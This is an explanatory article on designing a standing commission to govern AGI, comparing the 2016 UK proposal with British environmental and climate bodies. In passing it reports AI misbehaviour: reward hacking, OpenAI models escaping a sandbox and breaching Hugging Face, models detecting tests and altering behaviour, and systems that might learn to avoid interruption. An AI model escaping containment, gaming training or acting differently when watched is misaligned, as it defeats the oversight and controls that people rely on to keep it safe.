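# Standing commissions on the governance of artificial general intelligence

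## What a standing commission is, and what one on AGI would be asked to do

A standing commission is a permanent public body with a remit, a written statement of what it may examine, decide or recommend. Governments have created such bodies for pollution, nuclear reactors, research on human embryos and air crashes. Since 2016, when a committee of the British House of Commons recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, politicians, researchers and the heads of AI companies have proposed many designs for a body to oversee the most capable AI. They mainly have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, and superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. They disagree about what the body should cover and whom it should answer to, and it is an open question whether any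 commission could keep a dangerous system within limits.

### Five kinds of public body

The word "commission" in a body's name does not reliably indicate what the body does. The Congressional Research Service, in *Options for Establishing a Temporary Advisory Body* (2014), attributed some of the confusion in Washington to naming, because advisory bodies go by "board", "panel" or "task force", while some agencies with regulatory authority have "commission" in their titles. Sorting bodies by how long they last and what they can do is more reliable.

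- A one-off inquiry examines one event or problem, reports and closes. The US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 was one.
- A standing advisory body watches over a subject for years and makes recommendations, but cannot compel anyone to follow them. Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, founded in 1970, worked this way.
- An investigation board establishes the causes of accidents as they occur and publishes what it finds, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for American air crashes.
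- A licensing authority gives or refuses the permission that the law requires before an activity may begin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has this power over many medical devices.
- A task force is a team that a government assembles quickly for one urgent job, usually with no legal powers of its own. Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023 turned within months into a lasting institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models.

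Some bodies fit more than one of these categories. New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, is a permanent commission of inquiry. *Inquiries*, by the law firm Franks Ogilvie, calls that status unique. British royal commissions are normally one-off, but *The lost world of royal commissions*, by the Institute for Government, identifies a few permanent ones. One of them still spends the surplus from the Great Exhibition of 1851 on scientific and artistic education.

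The main reason to want a permanent commission is that temporary ones are slow and usually disperse before ministers respond. By the same think tank's figures, 20 of the 33 royal commissions set up since 1945 that reported took at least two years to produce a first report, and governments wound up four more before they had reported. Ministers took four years to reply to the 369 recommendations that the commission on legal services made in 1979. A one-off body has usually dispersed by then and cannot press for an answer. Delay would do more harm in AI, because an inquiry that sat for two years would be describing systems that most users had already abandoned. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, points out that the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 needed two updates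 that year because capabilities had moved faster than its annual cycle.

One risk of permanence is regulatory capture, in which a body that deals with the same few companies for decades comes to serve them. Permanence also does not give a body any additional powers.

### From publishing to halting

Those powers can be roughly ranked from weakest to strongest. A body with the weakest power can only publish, and it depends on newspapers, legislators or courts to act on what it says.

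A more powerful commission has the legal right to demand documents, testimony and access to systems. Without that right, it sees only what others choose to show it. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), observed that developers deal with AISI voluntarily and that the institute has no statutory power. Voluntary access can still be extensive. In November 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, agreed to give four outside evaluators access to source code, training data and some unreleased models, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026). But each evaluator's access depends on an agreement with the company it is evaluating. Parliamentary committees can also lack enforceable powers. Those at Westminster can call witnesses, but a witness who refuses faces no legal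 or financial penalty, according to the Institute for Government.

A duty to respond obliges a government or company to answer a recommendation publicly, usually by a deadline. It requires only an answer, but even that would have been an improvement for the commission on legal services. British select committees get something close to this by convention. The human rights committee published its report on AI on 14 September 2026, and *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026) gives 14 November as the date by which the government should reply.

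Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, which cannot start until it has convinced the authority. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that more than 1,250 medical devices using AI had FDA authorisation by early 2025. Most were narrow systems whose performance the agency's reviewers could still assess, and none used generative AI, which produces text or images. This record is encouraging for licensing in general, but it is weak evidence about licensing a general-purpose system, because reviewers would have no single intended use to test it against.

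The top rung is the power to halt an activity already under way. The FDA has this power too, as it can recall a product or withdraw its authorisation. But a body could have the power to halt without the power to license, so the order of the rungs is not strict. With AI, the timing of a halt matters as much as the authority to order it. A Commons committee heard in 2026 that some models cannot be reliably recalled once they have been widely copied, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. An order to stop such a model therefore has to come before its release.

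### AGI as a term in a remit

Any of these powers would require a legal definition of AGI, which is awkward to write. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and adapts the test batteries that psychologists use on people. On its scale, which covers ten areas such as reasoning and memory, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI by performance at most economically valuable work. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, prefers a scale of levels, according to The Decoder's article *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI can also match exceptional feats such as devising new scientific theories,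 and superintelligence goes further still. Legg expected three to six years between minimal and full AGI.

A commission whose powers began at "AGI" might start work years earlier or later depending on how its statute defined the term. Sarma and colleagues report that in planning exercises in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with the definition of AGI they used and the warning time they assumed. More measurement may not settle whether a system counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the dispute over a 2023 claim that an early frontier model showed "sparks" of AGI, in which the two sides largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted.

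A remit can also name dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattack, which Sarma and colleagues argue may well appear before AGI on any definition. Or it can set a threshold for the computing power used in training, which is easier to observe but is a crude guide to what a model can do, and developers can game it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the large companies that build the most powerful systems, rather than models or uses. It argues that risk increasingly comes from the software and computing power around a model as well as the model itself, and that any technical threshold soon goes out of date. This approach would not cover a small group running a copy of someone else's model.

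Even a company that wants a threshold has trouble specifying one. OpenAI has proposed capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts upcoming text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report.

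A commission's remit must also specify when in a system's life it applies. A remit that starts at release would miss the period, perhaps a long one, when a new capability exists only inside the company that built it. On this evidence, the term AGI is better used to name a commission's subject than to trigger its powers.

### Alignment and containment

Two tasks, alignment and containment, recur in nearly every proposal. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one way it can fail, called reward hacking, in which a model earns high marks in training without achieving the result its trainers wanted. Containment means measures that keep a hazardous system within set limits. It matters most where alignment is in doubt, but it may matter even where alignment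 is sound. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue that people could lose control of a fully aligned system if its abilities ran far beyond what they can understand.

Technical containment puts barriers around the system. Developers run it in a sandbox, an isolated software environment, and restrict which networks and tools it can reach and which staff can use it. They also guard the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. These barriers can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a sandbox and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It had first tried leaving a few limited connections open. Its own testing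 agents then found weaknesses in almost every connected service, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* (2026).

Legal containment limits what people and companies may train, use internally or release. The strictest form is a ban, which the Joint Committee on Human Rights has recommended for the development of very powerful systems such as AGI, according to *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, from the legal news service Mondaq. Milder forms allow the work under certain conditions.

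Technical barriers and legal limits depend on each other. A ban on release does little good if a thief can copy the model's weights, nor does a sandbox help much if a company under commercial pressure is free to open it. In 2026 that decision was usually the developer's. That summer, OpenAI chose to stop one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and to put its largest planned run on hold, and the decision about when to resume was also its own. A commission on AGI would have to check the technical barriers and either set the legal limits or advise those who do. Checking the barriers requires engineers with access to the systems. Setting the limits means deciding how much risk a society should bear, which engineers have no special claim to decide.

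### Who answers to whom

In political speech, "accountability" can mean almost any kind of good conduct. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined it narrowly enough to check whether it is present. He described it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

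Transparency alone does not meet this definition, because a company can post a safety report on its website without any particular forum examining it. Consultation does not meet it either, because it happens before the decision. Formal penalties are not essential. Bovens counts ombudsmen as forums although many of them cannot punish anyone, since bad publicity is itself a consequence and a parliament may act on what they expose. A commission with only the power to publish could therefore hold a developer to account, provided the developer was obliged to explain itself and somebody was likely to act on the findings. Bovens also separates accountability, which looks back at conduct, from control, which includes orders given in advance. Licensing is largely control in this sense, since it lets a commission prevent harm instead of only judging conduct afterwards.

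In a parliamentary democracy, civil servants answer to ministers, ministers to parliament and parliament to the voters, so everyone in the middle, as Bovens notes, is both forum and actor. A commission on AGI would also be both. Developers would explain their conduct to it, and it would have to explain its own conduct to someone else, including any licences it granted too easily and any warnings it failed to give. If the developers' duty to explain themselves is weak, the commission learns only what they choose to tell it. A weak duty on the commission would leave nobody well placed to notice if it were captured.

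Bovens names two practical difficulties that a commission on AGI would face. One is the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that no individual is clearly responsible. This is why courts and regulators often hold the organisation itself to account. The other is the "problem of many eyes", in which a body accountable to several forums is judged by several standards. For example, a minister may want a commission to work quickly, while a court reviews whether it acted lawfully.

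Rost points out that overseers must be able to evaluate what they oversee, but some recent models detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Even with full access to a model's weights and training records, a commission could still be unable to tell whether the system was safe. Rost's ratings of six existing arrangements are one analyst's judgements, and Rost acknowledges that the sample cannot separate the effect of powerful systems from the effect of weak institutions, but these limitations do not undermine the basic point about evaluation.

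### The position in December 2026

These questions have become practical. In June 2026 US export controls led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and by July the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator after Silicon Valley complained about ad hoc intervention, as Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* (2026). By then the heads of the leading laboratories accepted regulation and disagreed mainly about who should have the authority to regulate, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* (2026). No federal statute has followed. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026) described federal safeguards as still largely voluntary, with bills on audits and shutdown pending while several states went ahead with their own laws. In Britain, two parliamentary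 committees have called for a statutory AI regulator. Around the start of December, OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, but it said society should decide the level and did not specify who would enforce it.

### Six questions for every case

Political scientists compare unlike institutions by asking the same questions about each, a method they call structured, focused comparison. Six such questions suit a standing commission.

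1. What does it cover? The answer may be models, uses, companies or capabilities, and it may or may not include work inside a laboratory before release.
2. Who appoints it? Under Britain's Inquiries Act 2005, for instance, ministers set up an inquiry, choose its chair and write its terms of reference.
3. What can it see, and does its access rest on law or on consent?
4. What can it compel? This is its place on the ladder from publishing to halting.
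5. Who must answer it, and by when?
6. How can someone abolish it? A president can end a committee that exists by executive order with another order. A body on a statutory footing, with its existence and powers laid down in an act of the legislature, normally lasts until the legislature votes to remove it.

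## The British proposal of 2016 for a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence

In October 2016, a committee of British MPs recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Ministers never created it, although they later set up a weaker body with a similar subject. Because supporters of the commission made their case in public, readers can see which powers they wanted and which of those the MPs left out.

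### Mulgan's Machine Intelligence Commission

Geoff Mulgan, then chief executive of the British innovation foundation Nesta, had put forward a similar idea eight months earlier in a talk to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. Nesta published a paper based on the talk, *A machine intelligence commission for the UK* (Mulgan, 2016), which proposed a new public institution to help algorithms, machine learning and large-scale uses of data develop while protecting the public interest. (Machine learning software works out rules from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.) The institution would be able to "interrogate, inspect and influence" the technology.

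Mulgan's case for the commission was more about trust than danger. He thought the public would not trust the new tools unless a body of this kind could examine them, and that without trust the country would lose much of their benefit. He cited human fertilisation, biotechnology and energy as fields where institutions had earned trust and new industries had grown, and genetically modified crops and personal health data as fields where a lack of trust had held progress back.

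In a later overview of Nesta's work on AI, Mulgan described the commission as having "some formal powers of investigation and action". Powers of investigation would make it stronger than a body that can only publish, but "action" could mean almost any power beyond that.

Mulgan returned to the proposal a few months after making it, in a speech published as Nesta's *Political arithmetic*. Mulgan argued that it was neither fair nor realistic to expect private firms to solve problems that are public by nature, so the rules would have to involve "accountable public power". Mulgan also doubted that anyone could settle the ethics of data by deducing answers from general principles. People's willingness to share data depends heavily on context, so the discussion has to be about particular cases. If that is right, inspection is central to the commission's design, because a commission that reasons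 from cases has to be able to see them.

### What witnesses told the MPs

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began an inquiry in March 2016, after the government had failed to supply a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. For the resulting report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the committee received 67 written submissions, heard 12 witnesses and visited the London offices of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program had just beaten a champion at the board game Go.

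The proposal closest to the subject of this report came in joint evidence from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute. They suggested that Britain could best use its expertise through a "Warnock-Style" commission, named after the committee under Mary Warnock that examined the ethics of in vitro fertilisation in the early 1980s. Warnock's committee was a one-off inquiry, and a permanent licensing authority was created later. The term could therefore mean a temporary group of thinkers or the first step towards a regulator.

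Other witnesses cited aviation as a model. Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory thought people trust airlines partly because the industry is highly regulated, its safety record is excellent, and investigators examine accidents thoroughly. Philip Nelson of Research Councils UK, the umbrella body for public research funders, thought AI would probably need something like the Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates British flying, eventually. The committee also noted Mulgan's paper, which it said called for powers similar to those of the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an advisory body the government had by then disbanded.

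These four models have different functions: advising, licensing, regulating and investigating accidents. MPs who took all four seriously would have had to decide which function was most needed for AI.

Industry mainly objected to early rules. The trade association techUK warned that over-regulation or legislation at this stage could stall or stifle innovation and lose Britain its lead. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, similarly wanted regulation of driverless cars to wait until testing had shown what the problems were. But techUK also called governance frameworks "vital" as a way to discuss the legal and ethical questions. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, reported that researchers and companies were asking for legal and ethical governance so that they could plan. Nearly everyone who gave evidence could accept a commission that deliberated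 without regulating, which is probably a large part of why the MPs proposed one of that kind.

### The recommendation

The committee set out its proposal in paragraphs 71 to 74. It accepted industry's point that it was too soon for sector-wide regulation of a "nascent field", but held that scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social questions had to start at once. It argued for a permanent body because six issues (verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety) needed continuous monitoring in such a fast-moving field.

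Under the third paragraph, the commission would sit at the Alan Turing Institute and examine the social, ethical and legal implications of "recent and potential developments in AI". It would focus on establishing principles for developing and applying AI, and would advise the government of "any regulation required on limits to its progression". It would coordinate with a Council of Data Ethics, which the committee had recommended in an earlier report and the government had agreed to create, also at the institute.

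The committee wanted the commission's members to include lawyers, social scientists and philosophers as well as computer scientists, natural scientists, mathematicians and engineers, along with people from industry, campaigning organisations and the public. A programme of public dialogue would run alongside the commission. Such a broad membership is better suited to setting limits than to checking particular systems, and the committee did not mention any technical staff.

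The largest change from Mulgan's design was that the commission would not carry out inspections. The MPs quoted his complaint that working out what needed to be done was currently "no-one's job", and proposed giving that job to the commission, but without the powers in his design. They also made principles the commission's main product, although Mulgan had argued that principles settle little until people apply them to cases.

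### What the remit foresaw about AGI

The committee spent little time on AGI. It noted that general artificial intelligence "has not yet been developed", that experts disagreed about when it might arrive and whether it was possible, and that Stephen Hawking and others thought it would be a grave mistake to dismiss the idea as science fiction. At the launch, Tania Mathias, the committee's interim chair, said that AI had some way to go before it resembled the systems in Star Wars, and that existing machines had narrow and specific roles (WiredGov, *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot*, 2016).

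Even so, the remit would have covered AGI, because "potential developments" included systems that nobody had built. The commission's work did not depend on a definition of general intelligence, so it could have started immediately and continued as the technology advanced. The phrase about limits on AI's "progression" went further than most thinking of the time. Much of the discussion of rules in 2016 concerned uses such as driverless cars and weapons, whereas a limit on progression would apply to the capability itself, which is a form of legal containment as described earlier. The MPs didn't explain what such a limit might be or how anyone would measure it, so it is hard to know how seriously they meant it.

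The MPs also had a fair description of the problem researchers now call alignment, which they discussed under the heading of verification and validation. The committee wanted methods to confirm that AI was operating as intended and not producing unwanted behaviour. Innovate UK told the committee that there was no clear path to verifying systems whose behaviour changes over time. The committee also noted reports that DeepMind and Oxford academics were working on a "kill switch", code that would let people repeatedly interrupt a system without it learning to avoid or manipulate the interruptions.

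The committee did not foresee how much would come to depend on what happened inside a few companies. The proposed commission's remit did not exclude systems that a developer had built but not released, but the proposal included no means of informing the commission that such systems existed. Winfield had asked for the ability to inspect an algorithm after a disastrous decision. The committee reported this request but did not propose giving the commission that power. The committee's own visit to DeepMind had depended on the company's permission.

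Leighton Andrews of Cardiff Business School argues in *Algorithms, regulation and governance readiness* that large technology companies shape the debate about their own regulation because they hold information that governments lack. One example is a private introductory seminar on algorithms for the same Commons committee, where Facebook was among the presenters. This does not prove that anyone misled the MPs, who also took evidence from academics and regulators. But a commission without the power to demand information would have had to rely on companies in much the same way to learn about the newest systems.

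### No duty to respond

The remit also did not require the government to respond to the commission. This omission is surprising because the committee's own report contains two examples of what happens without such a requirement.

In March 2015 a minister, Greg Clark, accepted a recommendation to establish a leadership council for robotics and autonomous systems and told officials to carry it out, but they never did. When a committee of MPs asked why, the government answered that "things have moved on since then" and pointed to a lead official in one department and a meeting of senior officials. The committee found out only because it had the authority to ask, and it could only recommend the same council again.

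The other example was the UK Commission for Employment and Skills, which published a study in 2014 of how automation might change work. The government did not formally respond to the commission's reports, and the MPs saw no sign that it had engaged with the 2014 study. In July 2016, during the inquiry, ministers announced that they would wind up the commission.

The committee had recorded both episodes, yet it proposed another advisory body with no right to a reply and no statute to protect it. It may have assumed that select committees would press for replies, as this one had. That works while a committee stays interested, but MPs have many other subjects to cover, and a general election can interrupt an inquiry, as the 2017 election did when it suspended the committee's inquiry into algorithms.

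### From a promised council to a government unit

The first reactions were cautious. The Royal Society (2016), Britain's national academy of sciences, responded on the day the report appeared by pointing to a review of data governance it was already conducting with the British Academy. The Alan Turing Institute (2016), the proposed host, wrote to the committee about the commission nine days later.

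The government's reply came out on 16 January 2017 as *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2017), which is listed under the committee's current name. In a Royal Society (2017) statement, the co-chairs of the data governance review welcomed what they called a signal that ministers would draw on expertise to find the best principles and the soundest regulation. Drawing on expertise is a much smaller commitment than establishing a permanent body of experts, and no commission followed.

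The idea returned in a different form at the election that June. *Algorithmic Regulation* (Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017) records that the winning Conservative manifesto promised a Data Use and Ethics Commission to advise regulators and Parliament, a sanctions regime and a power to raise a levy from social media companies. In an essay in that collection, Andrews was lukewarm about a single watchdog because it might lack the time and capacity for every issue, or delay innovation, and because regulators such as the Financial Conduct Authority already had experience with trading algorithms. Andrews preferred an umbrella body above stronger sector regulators. This is reasonable for algorithms that set prices or screen patients, but it works less well for AGI, because a general-purpose model still in the laboratory does not belong to any sector.

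In November 2017 the government announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. It replaced both the promised commission and the Council of Data Ethics, which had not appeared in the form ministers agreed to. Mulgan noted in an article for Nesta that the government had called the Centre an "advisory body" and committed £9 million to it, but had given no detail on its powers, roles or people. He also proposed tests of whether governments were serious about regulating AI. The first was whether new institutions had the power to set standards, investigate abuses and, if necessary, impose penalties. Nesta later described the Centre as the implementation of its 2016 proposal. That description is fair on subject matter, but an advisory body without legal powers fails Mulgan's first test.

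By 2018 the government had added an Office for AI and an AI Council alongside the Centre, and had made the Turing Institute the national centre for AI research. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018) questioned whether ministers had planned these bodies together and, as Andrews recounts, called for them to agree their work programmes with one another every quarter. The Lords also hoped that the Centre would write an ethical code for all sectors that could later become the basis of a statute. Bovens's problem of many hands applies to overseers as well as to companies, and with the work spread over four institutions, it was hard to say which one was responsible for noticing a dangerous development.

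Ministers had said in 2018 that they intended to put the Centre on a statutory footing, but they never did, and it remained part of a government department. By September 2023 the government had assembled a separate team for the most advanced AI models, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute. That month, without needing a vote in Parliament, it disbanded the Centre's advisory board of outside experts. In February 2024, again without needing a vote, it renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

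## The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution and the Climate Change Committee

The commission that MPs proposed in 2016 would have advised the government without a statutory basis, as the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution did from 1970 until ministers closed it in 2011. Mulgan took the Royal Commission as a model. The Climate Change Committee, which Parliament set up in 2008, gives similar advice on climate change alone, but under an act that obliges ministers to consider the advice and reply to it. Neither body could order a government or a company to do anything, so comparing their records gives some idea of what a statute adds to advice.

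### A commission under royal warrant

The Commission's royal warrant is dated 20 February 1970, according to the legislative schedule *Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution*. A royal warrant is an order that the monarch signs on ministers' advice, without a vote in Parliament. This one required the Commission to advise on pollution at home and abroad, on whether research into it was adequate, and on "the future possibilities of danger to the environment". The last phrase let members study hazards that had not yet appeared, much as "potential developments" would have done in the 2016 proposal. Lawton, Owens and Eddy (2006), writing from inside the Commission, explain in *The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution* that members also read "pollution" broadly.

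The Commission normally chose its own subjects, and ministers directed the choice only three times in the 36 years to 2006. It also asked outsiders for suggestions. Before its 27th report, the Royal Society's *RCEP* (2005) recommended a study of how environmental policies are implemented, but the Commission chose novel materials, including nanoparticles, because industry was developing them quickly and few rules yet applied. A minister with no policy on nanoparticles would have had little reason to request that report.

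In 2006 the Commission had 14 part-time members, who typically served for about six years. They came from the biological, physical and social sciences, and some had experience of industry or farming. They sat as individuals and did not represent interest groups. Hansard (1979), the official record of Parliament, lists the philosopher Mary Warnock among that year's appointments. Members liked to distinguish a "committee of experts" from an "expert committee", meaning that people from different disciplines would question how a problem had been framed as well as how to solve it.

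With a small secretariat, the Royal Commission's members reviewed the scientific literature, took written and oral evidence, held seminars and made site visits, including a trip together on a trawler. This method suits a subject with a large open literature, which unreleased AI models do not have.

### Lead in petrol and the 60 per cent cut

In the early 1980s, the government was resisting a campaign to remove lead, which is toxic to children's brains, from petrol. After the Commission published *Lead in the Environment* in 1983, the government reversed its position and backed the move to lead-free fuel. Lawton and colleagues credit a "skilful report" for the change, but they are hardly neutral. The campaign had already put ministers under pressure, so the report may have mattered mainly by giving them a respectable reason to change their minds, which is still useful.

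The climate recommendation took longer to be adopted. In June 2000 the Commission's 22nd report, *Energy: The Changing Climate*, proposed cutting Britain's carbon dioxide emissions by 60 per cent by 2050. By 2006 this was a goal of government policy but not yet a legal duty. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, a minister could generally change the percentage cut required around 2020 only after significant developments in climate science or international law. For the first such change, the Act counted scientific developments from June 2000, the date of the Commission's report.

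By then the 60 per cent figure was out of date. The new Climate Change Committee recommended a cut of at least 80 per cent, covering all greenhouse gases, and Parliament adopted it. In 2019 ministers and Parliament raised the target to 100 per cent, known as net zero. The Commission's figure never became the legal limit, but by proposing it the Commission had established that it was reasonable to have a long-term national limit.

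Two reports from 1976 fit the same pattern or come close to it. One proposed a single system for controlling pollution of air, water and land. The government of the day found this too radical, but such a system was essentially in place thirty years later. The other report opposed any major expansion of nuclear power until somebody had shown "beyond reasonable doubt" that its most radioactive waste could be dealt with safely. This is the Commission's nearest equivalent to a limit on AI development, because it would have allowed growth only after a safety problem was solved.

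### Slow influence and a quick closure

Susan Owens, a Commission member from 1998 to 2008, later studied its whole history in *Knowledge, Policy and Expertise* (2015). The Oxford environmental lawyer Fisher reports in a review, *The Enigma of Expertise*, that Owens found several kinds of influence. Some reports were "direct hits", and the one on lead in petrol looks like an example. Others worked by "slowly changing the frame" in which officials and politicians saw a problem. Much of the success came when a recommendation happened to suit the political mood. Owens rejects the simple model in which experts supply an answer and governments act on it.

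If Owens is right, an adviser has little control over when its advice takes effect. Britain could wait decades for integrated pollution control, but a commission on AGI might not have that long.

Owens also found that the Commission had to combine independence with close contact with government. Its warrant gave it formal autonomy, but it would have had little effect on officials if it had stayed aloof from them. In its last 15 years it also had to satisfy growing demands for financial accountability. The European Union Committee's *Correspondence with Ministers October 2006 to April 2007* records that by 2006 Defra, the Commission's sponsoring department, was reviewing its effectiveness and asking whether its function was "still necessary".

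The warrant did not guarantee the Commission a reply. By custom the government published a detailed response within about a year, and by 2006 it had failed to do so for only two reports, on transport in 1994 and aviation in 2002. Lawton and colleagues describe both reports as contentious for governments of any party, so the custom failed on subjects where ministers most needed pressing.

The coalition government that took office in 2010 abolished the Commission as part of a wider cut to arm's-length public bodies, which the press called a "bonfire of the quangos". Caroline Spelman, the environment secretary, announced changes to more than 30 of Defra's roughly 90 bodies. According to the announcement, carried in the British Ecological Society's *Defra Abolishes Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution*, many of them dated from a time when environmental concerns were less mainstream, and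 government now did most of their work as a matter of course. Spelman also cited the need to reduce the deficit.

The first argument makes the Commission's success a reason to close it. It also leaves out the difference between a department doing environmental work and an outside body judging that work. But no statute had established the Commission, so ministers could close it without winning a vote to repeal one. Its record shows that such an adviser can get a limit considered and sometimes adopted, but depends on ministers to respond to its advice and to keep it in existence.

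### What the Climate Change Act requires

The Climate Change Committee's designers drew on monetary policy, in which independent central banks set interest rates because elected politicians are tempted to think short-term. Unlike a central bank, the Committee only recommends emissions limits, which ministers and Parliament then set.

Those limits, called carbon budgets, each cap the country's net greenhouse gas emissions over five years. The Act sets out the following cycle.

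1. The Committee recommends a level for the budget, gives its reasons, and publishes the advice. It must do this at least six months before the deadline for setting the budget.
2. The secretary of state must take the advice into account before putting a draft order to Parliament, which has to approve it. If the order sets a different level from the one the Committee recommended, the secretary of state must publish the reasons.
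3. The deadline is 30 June in the twelfth year before the budget period starts. The budget for 2038 to 2042 was therefore due by 30 June 2026, as Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government* noted.
4. The secretary of state must then lay before Parliament the policies that are meant to meet the budget, with timescales.
5. Every year, normally by 30 June, the Committee reports to Parliament on progress, on what more the country needs to do, and on whether it is likely to meet its budgets and the 2050 target.
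6. By 15 October the secretary of state must lay before Parliament a response to the points the Committee raised.

Ministers may give the Committee directions about how it works, but the Act forbids them to direct the content of its advice. They can still weaken it, because they appoint its members and set its grant. Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2018), in *The role of independent bodies in climate governance*, put the Committee's average budget at £3.7 million a year, with a staff of about 30. They call its financial dependence on the government it scrutinises a "clear shortcoming", although they found no evidence that it had done harm. They also report that ministers had turned down some proposed members and were slow to approve others.

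The Committee may gather information, but Part 2 of the Act, which sets out its functions, gives it no right to demand any from companies. This has mattered less because the Act also requires the government to publish the country's emissions every year, so anyone can compare them with the carbon budget. AI has no comparable annual figure, so an AGI commission would need stronger powers to obtain information than the Committee has.

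The Act's main duties also fall on ministers. A carbon budget affects a carmaker only through the separate rules that ministers make to meet it. A similar law for AI would oblige a government to keep development within a limit, but the government would need another law to bind the developers.

### The duty to respond

The Act specifies which minister must respond, and others can later use the written reply. *Climate Policy Councils* (2021), a comparative report by the Global Challenges Foundation, found that a legal duty to respond strongly influences the impact of the councils' advice.

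The replies look thorough. The UK government's response to the Committee's 2025 report on emissions includes a table of answers from central departments that runs to about 110 pages. But a department can satisfy the duty to reply without agreeing to do anything. The *Government response to the Climate Change Committee 2025 adaptation progress report*, for example, says that the energy department "will consider" introducing resilience standards. In replies from earlier years, Averchenkova and colleagues found many similar offers to "explore" or "consult on" a proposal.

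The Committee cannot impose consequences itself. Parliament is the forum in Bovens's sense, since it receives both the Committee's report and the government's reply. Campaigners can also go to court if ministers fail in their legal duties. Friends of the Earth and others did so in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Friends of the Earth v Secretary of State* (2024), and the High Court ruled the government's plan for meeting its carbon budgets unlawful. The court could do this because the limits and the duty to plan for them were in an act, which it could enforce whether or not ministers liked the Committee's advice.

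An October reply to a June report is prompt by the standards of royal commissions, and emissions change little in between. A commission on AGI would need shorter deadlines for urgent warnings.

### How Parliament uses the advice

To measure the Committee's influence, Averchenkova and colleagues searched Hansard from December 2008 to May 2018 for its name. They also examined the debates on carbon budgets, an energy bill and flooding. They recorded whether each speaker supported the Committee, used its evidence for or against the government, and wanted more or less action.

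One study found 856 mentions of the Climate Change Committee in Parliament, 484 in the Commons and 372 in the Lords. From 2010 to 2017, members of both Houses cited the Committee almost five times as often as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the main international scientific body on the subject. The ratio of its mentions to mentions of "climate change" rose from about 7 per cent in 2010 to 13 per cent in 2017. Labour, in opposition for most of the period, made about 60 per cent of the Commons mentions and the Conservatives just under 25 per cent. No prime minister had mentioned the Committee.

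In the carbon budget debates, fewer than 13 per cent of references to the Committee criticised it. About two-thirds of the references that took a position on the government were critical of it, and every speaker who used the Committee's work to call directly for action wanted more action. *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) concluded that the Committee acts mainly as a "knowledge broker" that supplies trusted information. The paper found little sign that governments used the Committee to justify decisions they had already made.

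These counts measure attention better than influence, since an MP can cite a report and still lose the vote. The Committee's chair at the time, Lord Deben, sat in the Lords and made 5.8 per cent of the mentions. Fankhauser is a former member of the Committee. Even so, the figures show how a body without power can make it politically harder for ministers to refuse its advice, by giving their opponents numbers that both sides accept. A follow-up by Averchenkova and Machani (2026), in *Democratic Innovations for Climate Transitions*, draws on more than 1,700 parliamentary contributions from 2019 to 2025, so members of Parliament do not seem to have lost interest.

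### Targets accepted, measures refused

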